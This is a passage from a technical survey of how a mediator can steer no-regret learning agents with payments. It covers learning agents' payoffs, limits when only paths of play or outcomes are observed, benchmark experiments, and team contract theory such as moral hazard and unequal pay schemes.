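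In the provider game with agent 2 on the fast provider, agent 1's payoffs on this scale are 0.25 for fast and 0.5 for slow. The balancing payments are 1.125 for fast and 0.875 for slow, which bring both totals to 1.375. The mediator can find these payments without knowing the payoffs. It starts with a payment of 1 for each provider, and after every round it lowers the payment for the provider that agent 1 picked and raises the other by the same amount.

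The payments may never converge, but their average converges to the balancing payments. If the payoffs u are shifted to add up to zero, the average payments approach 1 − u, so the mediator can estimate the shifted payoffs by subtracting the average payments from 1. This works even if the agent has memory, because the proof relies only on the agent's regret over the whole run, not on its response to any particular offer. For an agent with m actions and regret of at most C√T after T rounds, the mediator learns the payoffs to within ε in a number of rounds proportional to (m³ + C²m²)/ε².

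#### Signals for several agents

With several agents, the mediator has to learn each agent's payoffs separately for every combination of the others' actions. For each combination, it pays each of the others 2 for playing its assigned action, which makes that action better than any alternative by at least 1, and adjusts the payments of the agent whose payoffs it is learning as before.

The agents' memories now cause a different problem. Suppose the mediator has paid an agent to pick the fast provider in half the rounds and the slow one in the other half, and the agent did so. Leaving aside the game's own payoffs, it has earned about 1 per round more than it would have by always picking the same provider. After 10,000 such rounds, it could make thousands of bad choices and still have no regret, so its behaviour would reveal little about its preferences.

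Zhang, Lin and colleagues therefore let the mediator send private signals. The mediator uses one signal to tell an agent which action to play, and a special signal to tell it that the mediator is now studying its payoffs. They assume that agents have low regret for each signal separately, as they would by running a separate learning algorithm for each one. The surplus an agent earned while following instructions then does not affect its behavior under the special signal.

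Yorulmaz and Başar go further by giving each trial price its own signal, which makes trial prices work again. An agent might choose either way when the price is near its point of indifference, so the mediator tests two prices, one on each side of the midpoint of the remaining range. At least one of them is far enough from the point of indifference for the agent's choice to be clear. If the agent plays the action in at least three quarters of the rounds, the price was roughly high enough. If it does so in at most a quarter, the price was roughly too low. Each pair of tests shrinks the range by at least a tenth. With two agents whose regret is at most √T, the first pair takes 9,216 rounds at each price.

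### What behaviour cannot reveal

An agent's choices depend only on how its own actions compare, so the mediator can learn only these differences. Take the prisoner's dilemma and add 5 to each player's payoff whenever the other player defects:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 5, 5 |
| Player 1 defects | 5, 5 | 6, 6 |

Each player still gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator and 1 by defecting against a defector, so it responds to every offer exactly as in the original game. But mutual defection is now the best outcome, with a welfare of 12. The mediator can learn from the players' behaviour that mutual cooperation would cost it 4, because the price formula uses only these gains, but it cannot learn whether mutual cooperation gives higher welfare than mutual defection.

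A mediator that wants to maximise welfare therefore needs other evidence about how agents affect each other. The theory avoids this problem by assuming that the mediator knows how much it values each outcome. Yorulmaz and Başar tested their method on a stag hunt in which the mediator's objective was the players' average payoff, and they gave the mediator that average for every outcome.

### The cost in rounds and money

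Zhang, Lin and colleagues prove that learning all the payoff differences to within ε takes at most p(M, C)/ε² rounds, where p is a polynomial and M is the number of combinations of actions in the game. Halving ε quadruples this bound.

No method can improve much on this dependence on ε. An agent with regret of up to C√T can behave exactly as if its payoffs were slightly different, and the mediator cannot detect this until it has watched at least C²/(4ε²) rounds. The number of rounds must also grow almost in proportion to M, since the mediator sees only one combination of actions per round and has to learn about all of them. Yorulmaz and Başar's method comes close to this limit, with a bound proportional to M rather than to a higher power of M.

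M grows exponentially with the number of agents. With ten agents and four actions each, the mediator would have to study each agent against 262,144 combinations of the others' actions. That makes about 2.6 million investigations, each taking many rounds.

The money needed also grows with the number of rounds. To prove this, Zhang, Lin and colleagues add an agent that can switch the game off for everyone else. This agent earns 1 in each round it switches the game off and nothing otherwise, so the mediator must pay it at least 1 per round to keep the game on. The mediator can learn about the other agents only while the game is on, so it must pay at least 1 for every round it needs to learn about them. A fixed budget therefore limits how precisely it can learn their payoffs.

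The first version of the paper describes an exception for a single agent that never plays dominated actions. The mediator raises its offer for an action very slowly and stops when the agent switches to it. The mediator pays nothing until the switch, so the total payment has a limit that does not depend on the precision, but this method takes more rounds than halving the range.

Reports of average payments can leave out the cost of learning. In Yorulmaz and Başar's simulated stag hunt, the players soon followed the mediator's recommendations, and average payments then fell. But the published averages cover only the mediator's steering rounds and exclude the rounds in which it paid to learn.

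### Lasting payments that are worth making

Most of the steering results aim at an equilibrium and require average payments to vanish. Zhang, Lin and colleagues drop both requirements and let the mediator keep paying as long as it gets enough in return. Their solution concept, correlated equilibrium with payments, consists of a probability distribution μ over combinations of recommended actions and a schedule of payments. Each agent must do best, counting payments, by following its recommendation if the others follow theirs. If U₀ is what an outcome is worth to the mediator, the value of the arrangement is

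F = the average over μ of [U₀(a) − P₁(a) − … − Pₙ(a)]

where Pᵢ(a) is the payment to agent i when the mediator recommends the combination a and everyone follows.

In the original prisoner's dilemma, a mediator whose objective is welfare does best with the cheap arrangement described earlier. The mediator pays one player 1 to cooperate while the other defects, and a coin toss each round decides who cooperates. This arrangement has a value of 4, compared with 2 for paying both to cooperate. The coin toss removes the unfairness of always asking the same player to cooperate. Counting payments, each player gets 3 on average, as much as from mutual cooperation without payments. The mediator pays 1 per round instead of 4, but has to keep paying for as long as the game lasts.

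The mediator can sometimes pay less if payments depend on its recommendations as well as the actions. In one of Zhang, Lin and colleagues' examples, player 1 wants the two players' choices between X and Y to differ, player 2 wants them to match, and the mediator wants to avoid both playing X, whatever it has to pay. It recommends each of the other three combinations a third of the time. When it tells player 2 to play X, player 2 knows that player 1 will play Y and so needs a payment of 1 to comply, which makes the average cost 1/3. If the mediator instead paid player 2 for playing X regardless of the recommendation, player 2 would be tempted to play X when told to play Y, and preventing this would cost more.

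Let F* be the highest value that any such arrangement can reach. Zhang, Lin and colleagues prove that against some no-regret learners, no mediator can average more than F* plus a term that shrinks like 1/√T, even if it knows all the payoffs from the start. They also give a method that guarantees a mediator who starts without this knowledge at least F* minus a term that shrinks like T^(−1/4), against any no-regret learners. In the long run, F* is therefore the most a mediator can guarantee itself, though it may do better against learners that are easier to exploit.

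The method learns the payoffs, uses a linear program to compute the best arrangement for the estimated game, and then steers the agents to it. Each agent receives its planned payment plus 2ε to cover errors in the estimates and a small bonus for complying. The loss from having to learn shrinks like T^(−1/3), faster than the loss from steering, so over a long enough run, not knowing the payoffs adds relatively little to the total loss. With ten agents and four actions each, however, a million rounds would be too few to begin every investigation.

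Zhang, Lin and colleagues leave open whether a mediator can steer without learning the whole game. The price formula suggests that it often can if it already has a target, because the price depends only on what each agent would gain by leaving the target while the others stay. With ten agents, the mediator would need ten investigations instead of 2.6 million, so most of the learning is needed to choose the target.

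### Agents that hide what they want

These methods assume that agents keep a separate memory for each signal. Programmers can build agents this way, but a mediator cannot force them to. An agent that recognises the same game behind every signal has good reason to pool its experience across signals. Yorulmaz and Başar, who rely on this assumption most heavily, say that relaxing it is an important direction for future work. The revised method of Zhang, Lin and colleagues also requires the mediator to observe the probabilities with which agents choose their actions, whereas Yorulmaz and Başar's requires only the actions themselves.

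A more serious assumption is that agents do not distort their behaviour to earn more later. Regret is calculated from the offers the mediator actually made, although different behaviour would have led to different offers. An agent can therefore have no regret and still earn much less than it could have by misleading the mediator.

Suppose the mediator tests offers for 100 rounds on the firm that would stop using its price-lookup tool for a payment of 0.05, and then pays the price it has learned for 1,000 rounds. If the firm refuses every offer below 0.50, it gives up less than 45 during the tests and gains 450 afterwards, because the mediator pays ten times what was needed in each later round.

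*Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) studies this behaviour in games where a principal moves first and a single agent responds, such as a seller setting prices for a returning customer. Its remedy is for the principal to wait before acting on what it learns. If an agent values a payoff in the next round at γ times the same payoff now, and the principal waits D rounds before reacting to what the agent does, the agent gives up at most γ^D/(1 − γ) in any round to mislead the principal. The principal then needs only a learning method that tolerates small errors.

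With payoffs between 0 and 1, keeping this amount below 0.05 requires a delay of 51 rounds if γ is 0.9 and 757 rounds if γ is 0.99. A γ of 0.99 might suit an agent with a 1% chance of leaving the market after each round. But if a firm discounts money by 5% a year and its AI agents play 1,000 rounds a day, γ is so close to 1 that the delay would exceed 300 years. The remedy therefore seems weakest against agents that stay indefinitely and play rounds quickly, unless the mediator can limit how long each one takes part.

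*Learning to Lead* (Wu, Zhong and Yang, 2025) uses a similar delay in a harder setting. The agent has a new private type in each round and may misreport it, and the principal sees only the reports and its own rewards. The principal still learns the best policy, with a total loss that grows roughly like √T over T rounds. This loss is measured against the best policy that respects the agent's incentives, so incompatible types remain incompatible.

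Both results concern a single agent. In a group, an agent could also mislead the mediator about another agent. In the provider game, for example, the mediator measures agent 1's preferences while it pays agent 2 to stay in place, and agent 2 could spoil the measurement by moving.

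## Seeing only the path of play

In a game with several steps, a mediator that sees only the path of play can still steer agents that learn by repetition. But it has to promise much larger amounts than one that sees full strategies, and its average payments shrink more slowly. To isolate the effect of seeing less, suppose again that the mediator knows the agents' payoffs and has a target.

### When a promise depends on an unseen plan

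Some promises still work when the mediator sees only the path of play. If agent 1 picks a provider first and agent 2 responds, the mediator can promise to compensate agent 1 for a collision on the fast provider. The mediator can see any collision, and none happens when both agents follow the target, so it pays nothing for this promise once they have learned to do so.

The difficulty arises when the path of play doesn't show an agent's reason to deviate. For example, suppose there are two hunters and two equally likely kinds of day. On solo days, hunter 2 hunts alone and gets 1/2 for hare and nothing for stag. On joint days, hunter 1 chooses first. If it goes after hare, it gets 1/2 and the day ends. If it goes after stag, hunter 2 chooses too, and both get 1 if hunter 2 also goes after stag and nothing otherwise. Hunter 2 never knows which kind of day it is, so it has to make the same choice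 on both.

It is an equilibrium for both hunters to hunt stag, and also for both to hunt hare, which gives half the welfare. Suppose hunter 1 plans to hunt hare. Hunter 2's choice then matters only on solo days, when hunting stag earns it 1/2 less than hunting hare. To make stag as good as hare, the mediator must pay hunter 2 at least 1/2 for hunting stag alone. But hunter 2 also hunts stag alone on half of all days in the stag equilibrium, so the mediator would pay an average of 1/4 per day forever. A mediator that saw full strategies could limit this payment to times when hunter 1 planned to hunt hare. A mediator that sees only the path of play cannot, because a solo day looks the same whatever hunter 1 had planned.

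*Steering No-Regret Learners to Optimal Equilibria* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023), the first version of their steering paper, gives an example with the same problem. In such games, a mediator that sees only the path of play cannot make the best equilibrium dominant without also making payments in equilibrium.

This mediator sets a payment for each way the game can end, and an agent's expected payment is the average of these amounts, weighted by how likely each ending is. The full-observation rule does not have this form. The part that keeps its payments nonnegative depends on the other agents' plans in a way that no such average can reproduce, and the rule may also pay for plans at points that play never reaches.

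The mediator can still bring the two hunters to the good equilibrium, but only one after the other. It promises to compensate hunter 1 if hunter 1 goes after stag and hunter 2 then goes after hare. The mediator can see this outcome, and it never happens at the target. Hunter 1 learns to hunt stag, which then gives hunter 2 its own reason to do the same. While hunter 1 is still learning, hunter 2 may learn to hunt hare even more often. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, some agents likewise moved away from the target before they moved towards it.

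### A stag hunt that defeats any fixed cap

The compensation in the two-hunter game is small, but Zhang and colleagues constructed a larger stag hunt in which it has to be huge. There are n hunters and n + 1 equally likely kinds of day. On each of n kinds, a different hunter is alone and gets 1/2 for choosing hare and nothing for choosing stag. On the remaining kind, they all hunt together. A randomly chosen hunter decides first and the others follow in turn. If anyone chooses hare, the hunt ends immediately and everyone gets nothing. If they all choose stag, each gets 1. As before, no hunter knows what kind of day it is.

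Suppose everyone hunts hare. A hunter that switches to stag gives up 1/2 on its solo days, or 1/(2(n + 1)) on average. Its switch changes the path in only two situations:

- The hunter is alone and goes after stag, which has probability 1/(n + 1).
- The hunter decides first in a joint hunt and goes after stag, and the next hunter goes after hare. This has probability 1/(n(n + 1)).

A payment in the solo case would recur in the good equilibrium. A payment in the joint case would not, but that case is so rare that the payment must be at least

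[1/(2(n + 1))] ÷ [1/(n(n + 1))] = n/2

With ten hunters, the mediator has to offset an average loss of 1/22 with a payment that is due once in 110 days, so it has to promise 5, five times the largest payoff in the game. With a thousand hunters, it would have to promise 500.

A mediator with a lower cap can compensate with recurring payments when a hunter goes after stag alone. If the ten-hunter mediator can promise only 1 in the joint case, it must also pay 0.4 each time a hunter does this, which costs about 0.36 per day in the good equilibrium. If it can promise nothing in the joint case, the cost is 0.45 per day, exactly what the hunters gain by moving from hare to stag. In this game, each unit added to the cap saves the mediator about 0.09 per day.

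Zhang and colleagues prove that for every fixed cap P, there is a game in which no mediator can steer every no-regret learner to the best equilibrium with vanishing average payments. They use the stag hunt with at least 4P hunters. Each day, the hunters look at the payments on offer and all hunt hare if that is an equilibrium. Otherwise, they play some other equilibrium. Because they play an equilibrium every day, they never have any regret.

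If some hunter chooses stag less than half the time, average welfare is well below the best possible. If every hunter chooses stag at least half the time, then hunting hare together cannot have been an equilibrium that day, so the payments must have given some hunter a reason to leave it. With this many hunters, a payment within the cap in the joint case provides at most half of the incentive needed, so the mediator must also offer that hunter at least 1/4 for hunting stag alone. The hunter chooses stag on at least half of its solo days, so the mediator pays at least 1/(8(n + 1)) per day on average. (Zhang and colleagues give twice this amount, apparently because of an arithmetic slip that does not affect the result.) The welfare shortfall and the payments therefore cannot both vanish.

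The theorem rules out a single cap that works for all games, but it does not show that the cap must keep rising over time within any one game. A cap chosen according to the number of agents might be enough.

### A payment rule with a growing cap

If the cap can depend on the game and the number of rounds, a simple rule steers all no-regret learners. After each round, the mediator checks the path:

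- If every agent followed the target, it pays each of them a small bonus α.
- If anyone deviated, it pays a large amount P to each agent that did not.

An agent that had no decision to make on the path of play counts as having followed the target. In the two-hunter game, hunter 2 therefore collects P whenever hunter 1 goes after hare on a joint day, even though hunter 2 did nothing. That money does not influence hunter 2's choice.

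The rule does not make the target dominant, so Zhang and colleagues need a longer proof than for full observation. They first show that two agents rarely deviate on the same path. Once one agent has deviated, any other agent can collect P by following the target, and an agent with low regret cannot often pass up that much money. So when an agent deviates, the others are almost always following the target. Because the target is an equilibrium, the deviating agent then gains nothing and forfeits the bonus. Its low regret therefore limits how often it deviates.

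A larger P makes double deviations rarer, but it also raises the stakes in each round and therefore the amount of regret an agent may build up. The bonus must be large enough to outweigh the remaining errors, which shrink only as P grows. If ε is the agents' average regret per round and |Z| is the number of ways the game can end, Zhang and colleagues set

α = 4 × √|Z| × ε^(1/4) and P = 2 × √|Z| × ε^(−1/4)

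The average payment to each agent is then at most 8 × √|Z| × ε^(1/4), and the directness gap, which measures the distance from the target, is at most 2√ε. For learners whose total regret grows like √T over T rounds, these are the rates without constants:

| What the mediator sees | Average payment | Directness gap | Cap per round | Rounds until the average payment is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full strategies | T^(−1/4) | T^(−1/4) | Fixed | 10,000 |
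| Path of play | T^(−1/8) | T^(−1/4) | Grows like T^(1/8) | 100 million |

The agents approach the target at the same rate whether the mediator sees their full strategies or only the path of play, but the mediator pays more when it sees only the path. To halve its average payment, it needs 16 times as many rounds if it sees full strategies and 256 times as many if it sees only the path. Over 100 million rounds, the total payment grows to about 1 million in the first case and 10 million in the second.

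The constants weaken the guarantee further. The theorem requires a bonus of at most 1, so it applies to the provider game with two moves in sequence, which has four endings, only after about 17 million rounds. After 100 million rounds, the bonus is 0.8 and the large payment is 40. The directness gap is then at most 0.02, but the bound on each agent's average payment is 1.6, more than the largest payoff in the game. With full observation, the mediator would have a bound of 0.34 after the same number of rounds.

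### Steering in benchmark games

Zhang and colleagues tested the rule on four standard games. One was the three-player version of Kuhn poker, a tiny poker game. In Sheriff, a smuggler may load illegal cargo and offer a bribe, and a sheriff decides whether to inspect. In the ridesharing game, two drivers compete for passengers on a small road map, and both earn nothing if they reach the same passenger at once. Their version of the board game Battleship uses two-by-two grids and gives each player two shots.

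The agents learned with CFR+, an algorithm developed to solve poker games. The mediator first computed the best equilibrium, let the agents learn for ten rounds without payments, and then started paying. Zhang and colleagues considered the theorem's constants too extreme for practical use, so they fixed P at 1, 2, 4 or 8 times the range of payoffs in the game and adjusted the bonus according to the agents' current distance from the target.

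In most cases, a multiple of 8 or less was enough to bring the agents exactly to the target in a finite number of rounds. The table gives approximate ranges from the charts for one kind of correlated equilibrium, in which the mediator recommends each move as the agent comes to it. The objective is welfare, except in Kuhn poker, where it is player 1's payoff because the players' payoffs always sum to zero.

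| Game | Range of the objective | Rounds shown | Largest payments, P at 1 times the range | Largest payments, P at 8 times the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | −0.2 to 0.2 | 30 | 8 | 60 |
| Sheriff | 0 to 12.5 | 40 | 50 | 300 |
| Ridesharing | 4.5 to 6 | 15 | 2 | 8 |
| Battleship | −0.75 to −0.55 | 60 | 2 | 3 |

Steering was fast but required large payments at first. In Sheriff, the mediator at times paid a player several times the game's total welfare in a single round. Higher payment caps made the agents converge faster but also increased the payments. Results varied widely across other kinds of equilibrium, which differ in how the mediator and the agents communicate. In the ridesharing game, the mediator paid nothing for two of these kinds, while some runs of Battleship and Kuhn poker took thousands of rounds.

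These results do not contradict the impossibility theorem, partly because CFR+ learners adjust to their accumulated experience, whereas the hunters in the proof return to hunting hare as soon as it becomes an equilibrium again.

The other reason is that the games have only two or three players. In a stag hunt with three hunters, the necessary promise is only 1.5, and a cap of 8 would be enough for up to 16 hunters. The experiments are good evidence that a mediator can steer a few ordinary learners with moderate promises. They don't show how well this would work with hundreds of agents that rarely meet, where the theory predicts that the largest promises are needed.

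### Finding the target from the path alone

The methods so far assume that the mediator knows the target in advance. Zhang and colleagues also showed how it can find the best equilibrium while steering from observed actions alone, but only in games where all agents move once. In a small share of rounds, their mediator recommends random actions and pays agents to follow them, which gives the agents a reason to take recommendations seriously. Payments, the directness gap and the shortfall from the best equilibrium all shrink at a rate of T^(−1/6).

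They left the question open for games with several steps. Yorulmaz and Başar answered it in November 2026 for a mediator that does not know the agents' payoffs either. Their mediator divides its time between learning and steering. It uses about T^(3/4) of the first T rounds for learning, or about 1% of them when T is 100 million. In the learning rounds, it tests trial prices as before, but for one decision point at a time.

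Two problems arise that did not exist in one-step games. First, an agent's choice may depend on how others would behave at points the mediator never sees. The mediator therefore promises the agent a higher payment if another agent leaves the prescribed plan, so that such deviations cannot make the prescribed play look worse than it is. Second, play may seldom reach the decision point. If play reaches it in a share ρ of rounds, the required test length grows like 1/ρ², so a point reached once in a hundred rounds takes 10,000 times as long to test as one reached every round. Yorulmaz and Başar prove that some dependence on ρ is unavoidable, although their lower bound grows only like 1/ρ.

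In the steering rounds, the mediator recommends moves and applies the payment rule of Zhang and colleagues. It keeps improving its recommendations, much as in the full-observation method. For two agents and 100 million rounds, the bonus is 0.1 and the large payment is 160. Over T rounds, apart from constants and logarithmic factors, average payments shrink like T^(−1/8), and the directness gap and the shortfall from the best equilibrium shrink like T^(−1/4). A mediator that knows the target from the start achieves the same rates.

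The constants are large because the mediator tests prices for every combination of the agents' complete plans. In two-player Kuhn poker, each player has six decision points with two options each, and therefore 64 complete plans. That makes 4,096 combinations and up to about 98,000 preferences to measure.

Yorulmaz and Başar simulated this game ten times, and payments and both gaps fell over the first 50,000 steering rounds. With the test lengths from the proof, a single price test would take more than a million rounds, so the simulations presumably used much shorter tests. In their simulated stag hunt, the agents first moved towards a 50% rate of hunting stag, because they had learned to follow advice that was still close to random. They moved on to stag only as the advice improved.

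Some agents have low regret overall but not under each signal separately. It is still unknown whether a mediator that sees only the path of play can find the best equilibrium of a game with several steps and steer such agents to it.

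## Seeing only outcomes

A mediator that sees only the path of play still knows what each agent did, but often a mediator doesn't know even that. For example, a client may learn only whether the software its agents wrote together passes the tests. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale* that no mature infrastructure yet exists for observing deployed agents in real time, given how many there are and how complex their work is.

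A mediator that sees only outcomes can attach payments only to results, which also depend on chance and on the other agents. It can usually make good behaviour an equilibrium at a moderately higher cost, but making it the only equilibrium can cost several times as much.

### Paying for success

Suppose two agents work on a project that either succeeds or fails. Each can work, which costs it 0.06, or shirk, which costs it nothing. The project succeeds with probability 0.2 if neither works, 0.3 if one does and 0.8 if both do. The agents care only about their own effort and what the mediator pays them.

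A mediator that sees actions pays each agent 0.06 for working, plus a tiny amount to break the tie. Working is then the dominant strategy for both agents, at a total cost of 0.12. The price formula gives the same figure, because each agent would gain 0.06 by shirking if it were not paid.

A mediator that sees only the outcome should pay after a success and never after a failure, because a payment for failure makes shirking more attractive. Feldman (2025), in *Combinatorial Contract Design*, notes that this simple form is optimal whenever there are just two outcomes and one agent, and models of teams use it too. Let p be the probability of success if an agent works and q the probability if it shirks, with the others' behaviour held fixed. If the agent's effort costs c and the mediator promises it b on success, it earns pb − c by working and qb by shirking. It therefore works if

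b ≥ c / (p − q)

The payment has to be at least the cost of effort divided by the amount that effort raises the chance of success. When the other agent works, this minimum is 0.06/(0.8 − 0.3) = 0.12. The mediator pays both agents 0.12 in 80% of plays, so joint effort costs it 0.192 on average.

That is 0.072 more than the effort costs. The agents keep the difference because an agent that shirked would still be paid whenever the project succeeded. In general, the expected payment to an agent is c/(1 − q/p). If success were impossible without the agent's effort, q would be zero and the mediator would pay only c, as it would if it could see the action. Here q/p is 3/8 and the mediator pays 0.096 per agent. As q gets closer to p, the expected payment grows without limit.

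### Why the free promises disappear

With payments of 0.12 on success, the agents' expected payoffs after the cost of effort are:

| | Agent 2 works | Agent 2 shirks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 works | 0.036, 0.036 | −0.024, 0.036 |
| Agent 1 shirks | 0.036, −0.024 | 0.024, 0.024 |

If agent 2 works, agent 1 is indifferent between working and shirking, so a slightly higher payment is enough to make it work. If agent 2 shirks, agent 1 does better by shirking too, because working alone raises the chance of success by only 0.1. Both agents shirking is therefore also an equilibrium, which makes the game a stag hunt.

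To rule out joint shirking, the mediator has to give one agent a reason to work even if the other doesn't. For agent 1, that requires a payment of 0.06/(0.3 − 0.2) = 0.6 on success. Agent 2 can then expect agent 1 to work, so it needs a payment of only 0.12. The mediator pays the total of 0.72 in 80% of plays, or 0.576 on average, which is three times the cost of making joint effort one equilibrium among several.

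A mediator that sees actions could get the same result without paying extra. It would keep the success payments just above 0.12 and promise agent 1 another 0.05 if it works while agent 2 shirks. Agent 1 would then work whatever agent 2 did, so agent 2 would work too, and the mediator would never have to pay the extra 0.05. But a mediator that sees only the outcome can't tell a success with one worker from a success with two. It can reward agent 1 for working alone only by paying it more for every success, including those where both agents work. Raising agent 1's payment from 0.12 to 0.6 costs 0.48 × 0.8 = 0.384 on average, which is the whole difference between 0.192 and 0.576.

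A mediator that sees only outcomes loses the most useful result of the theory with observed actions, that agents can be steered to any existing equilibrium at no cost. Suppose each agent gains 0.13 from success, apart from any payment by the mediator. Joint effort is then already an equilibrium, and a mediator that sees actions can select it for free. A mediator that sees only outcomes has to promise agent 1 a further 0.47 on success, and pays 0.376 on average, to move the agents there from another existing equilibrium.

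The difference determines which projects are worth steering. Joint effort raises the chance of success by 0.6. A mediator that sees actions gains from paying for joint effort if it values success at more than 0.2. A mediator that sees only outcomes must value success at more than 0.32 if the agents can be trusted to find the good equilibrium, and at more than 0.96 if they can't.

Intermediate amounts buy some protection. If the mediator promises both agents the same payment, each will work if it is sufficiently confident that the other will:

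| Payment to each agent on success | Expected total cost | Confidence needed in the other agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.192 | 100% |
| 0.15 | 0.24 | 75% |
| 0.20 | 0.32 | 50% |
| 0.30 | 0.48 | 25% |

A mediator that knows its agents usually cooperate might reasonably settle for one of the middle rows. Most recent work on computing contracts for teams makes the optimistic assumption. For example, *Budget-Feasible Contracts* (Feldman, Gal-Tzur and colleagues, 2025) requires only that the desired effort be an equilibrium, so its costs correspond to 0.192 here, not 0.576.

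### Unequal pay for identical agents

In the cheapest scheme that rules out joint shirking, agent 1 gets five times as much as agent 2 for the same work. After the cost of effort, agent 1 keeps 0.42 on average and agent 2 keeps 0.036. *Incentives and Discrimination* (Winter, 2024) explains why such inequality is a general feature of these schemes, a result first published in 2004.

In Winter's model, a project consists of n tasks, one per agent, and succeeds only if every task does. A task always succeeds if its agent works, and succeeds with probability α if the agent shirks. Suppose an agent expects k of the others to work. The project succeeds with probability α^(n−k−1) if the agent works too and α^(n−k) if it doesn't, so it needs

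v(k) = c / [α^(n−k−1) × (1 − α)]

The cheapest way to make joint effort the only equilibrium is to pay one agent v(0), the next v(1), and so on down to v(n − 1). The first payment makes working dominant for the agent that receives it. With three agents, an effort cost of 1 and α equal to 1/2, the payments are 8, 4 and 2. Since all three work and the project always succeeds, the mediator pays 14. It would pay 6 if joint effort had to be an equilibrium but not necessarily the only one, and 3 if it saw the agents' actions. With ten agents, the three totals are 2,046, 20 and 10. Hiding the agents' actions therefore raises the mediator's payments most in large groups, at least when one failure is enough to ruin the project.

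Tiny differences between agents determine who gets the large payment. If their effort costs are 1, 1.00001 and 1.00002, the best scheme pays them 8, 4.00004 and 2.00004. The agent with the lowest cost gets the most because the mediator prefers to apply the largest markup to the smallest cost. An owner would have good reason to protest if its agent got a quarter of what an almost identical agent got. If the mediator relied on owners to report their agents' costs, they would also have good reason to misstate them.

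Halac, Kremer and Winter (2021), in *Monitoring Teams*, credit Segal's papers of 1999 and 2003 with opening up this line of research, on contracts in which one agent's choice changes what the others stand to gain. Whether unequal pay is worthwhile depends on how the agents' efforts combine. The two-agent project makes this easy to see if the chance of success with a single worker changes and everything else stays the same:

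| Chance of success with 0, 1 and 2 workers | Payments for joint effort as an equilibrium | Expected cost | Payments for joint effort as the only equilibrium | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.8 | 0.12 and 0.12 | 0.192 | 0.60 and 0.12 | 0.576 |
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.20 and 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.20 and 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 0.2, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.60 and 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.60 and 0.60 | 0.96 |

In the first row the efforts are complements, so each is worth more when the other agent works. Winter proves that the cheapest schemes pay every agent a different amount exactly when efforts are complements. In the last row the efforts are substitutes, and each agent is tempted to let the other do the work. Paying both to work anyway is very expensive, even though there is no bad equilibrium to rule out.

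The inequality also depends on agents knowing each other's pay. If the offers are secret, a mediator can leave each agent unsure of its place in the order, and identical agents can then receive identical bonuses.

There is some evidence from people that the pattern of pay matters. Goerg's *What Kind of Reward Scheme Works Best to Induce High Effort* describes an experiment in which unequal rewards seemed more efficient when efforts were complements, while equal rewards led to more effort when efforts were substitutes. The direction of these results fits the theory, though people may also react to unequal pay for reasons the theory leaves out.

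### What the agents can see and agree on

The mediator can sometimes save money by letting the agents see more, even if it still sees only the outcome itself. Suppose agent 1 acts first and agent 2 observes what it did. If the mediator pays agent 2 slightly more than 0.12 on success, agent 2 works if agent 1 worked and shirks if agent 1 shirked. Agent 1's effort therefore raises the chance of success from 0.2 to 0.8, so agent 1 needs only 0.06/0.6 = 0.1 on success. The expected cost is 0.8 × 0.22 = 0.176, less than a third of the 0.576 that simultaneous moves require, and joint effort is still the only outcome if both agents respond rationally to what they see. Winter finds the same advantage for sequential work in the general model.

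Gershkov and Winter (2014), in *Formal vs. Informal Monitoring in Teams*, conclude that agents watching each other can replace some of the principal's own monitoring when their efforts are complements. If their efforts are substitutes, the best amount of monitoring by the principal does not depend on whether the agents watch each other.

Agents that can agree on a joint plan also cost less here. With payments slightly above 0.12, both agents prefer joint effort to joint shirking, so if they can talk and move together, they will leave the bad equilibrium without further help. Winter proves that with increasing returns, equal payments of v(n − 1) are enough for agents that can coordinate this way. A single owner of both agents costs even less to motivate. The owner compares the full 0.12 cost of effort with a rise of 0.6 in the chance of success, so a payment of 0.2 is enough, and the expected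 cost is 0.16.

This reverses the earlier lesson about collusion, because agents who are paid for success collect nothing by failing together. A platform that can pay only for results may therefore be at less risk from agents with a common owner than one that insures agents against each other's choices.

### Teams without outside money

All these schemes use the mediator's own money. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) instead considers a team that shares its output among its members. If they must share exactly what they produce, no sharing rule makes efficient effort an equilibrium.

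Suppose two agents choose how much effort to put in. Output is the sum of their efforts, and an effort of a costs an agent a²/2. The efficient choice is an effort of 1 from each, which produces 2 at a total cost of 1. If they split the output equally, each receives only half of what its extra effort produces, so each chooses an effort of 1/2. The surplus, output minus total cost, falls from 1 to 0.75.

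Cleverer sharing rules do not solve the problem. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) gives a full proof, but the example shows why. Suppose output is 1.9 instead of 2. Either agent could have caused this by reducing its effort from 1 to 0.9, which saves it 0.5 − 0.405 = 0.095. Because nobody knows which agent did it, the rule has to cut each agent's pay by at least 0.095 to deter both, or 0.19 in total. But output has fallen by only 0.1 and the team has to pay out everything that remains, so the cuts can total only 0.1.

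An outside party solves this by taking what the team forfeits. Suppose it pays each agent 0.9 if output reaches 2 and nothing otherwise. An agent that does its part nets 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and if it reduces its effort at all, it loses the whole bonus. The outside party never needs its own money, because it keeps 0.2 when the agents comply and the entire output when they don't. Holmstrom concluded that an important role for a principal is to run schemes like this, which do not balance the budget.

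Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, points out two weaknesses. After a shortfall, all the team members would prefer to drop the contract and share the output, so someone has to enforce it. An outsider who collects the forfeited output will gladly enforce it, but then profits when the team fails and might even help cause the failure. The scheme also doesn't eliminate bad equilibria. If agent 2 does nothing, agent 1 would have to reach the threshold alone, at a cost of 2 for a bonus of 0.9, so it does nothing either.

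Rasmusen also found an exception for agents that dislike risk. After a shortfall, the team holds a lottery in which one random member receives everything and all the others pay a fine. No money leaves the team, but sufficiently risk-averse agents will work to avoid the lottery. Rasmusen calls this a massacre contract and proves that if any budget-balancing contract works for a team of identical agents, this one does too. The contract seems less promising for a firm that runs thousands of AI agents, since the gains and losses from many lotteries would largely cancel out.

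When everyone can see actions, a team can avoid this difficulty with fines like Polevoy and Dziubiński's, which an agent that deviates pays to the agent that complied. If actions are hidden, nobody knows who should pay whom after a bad outcome.

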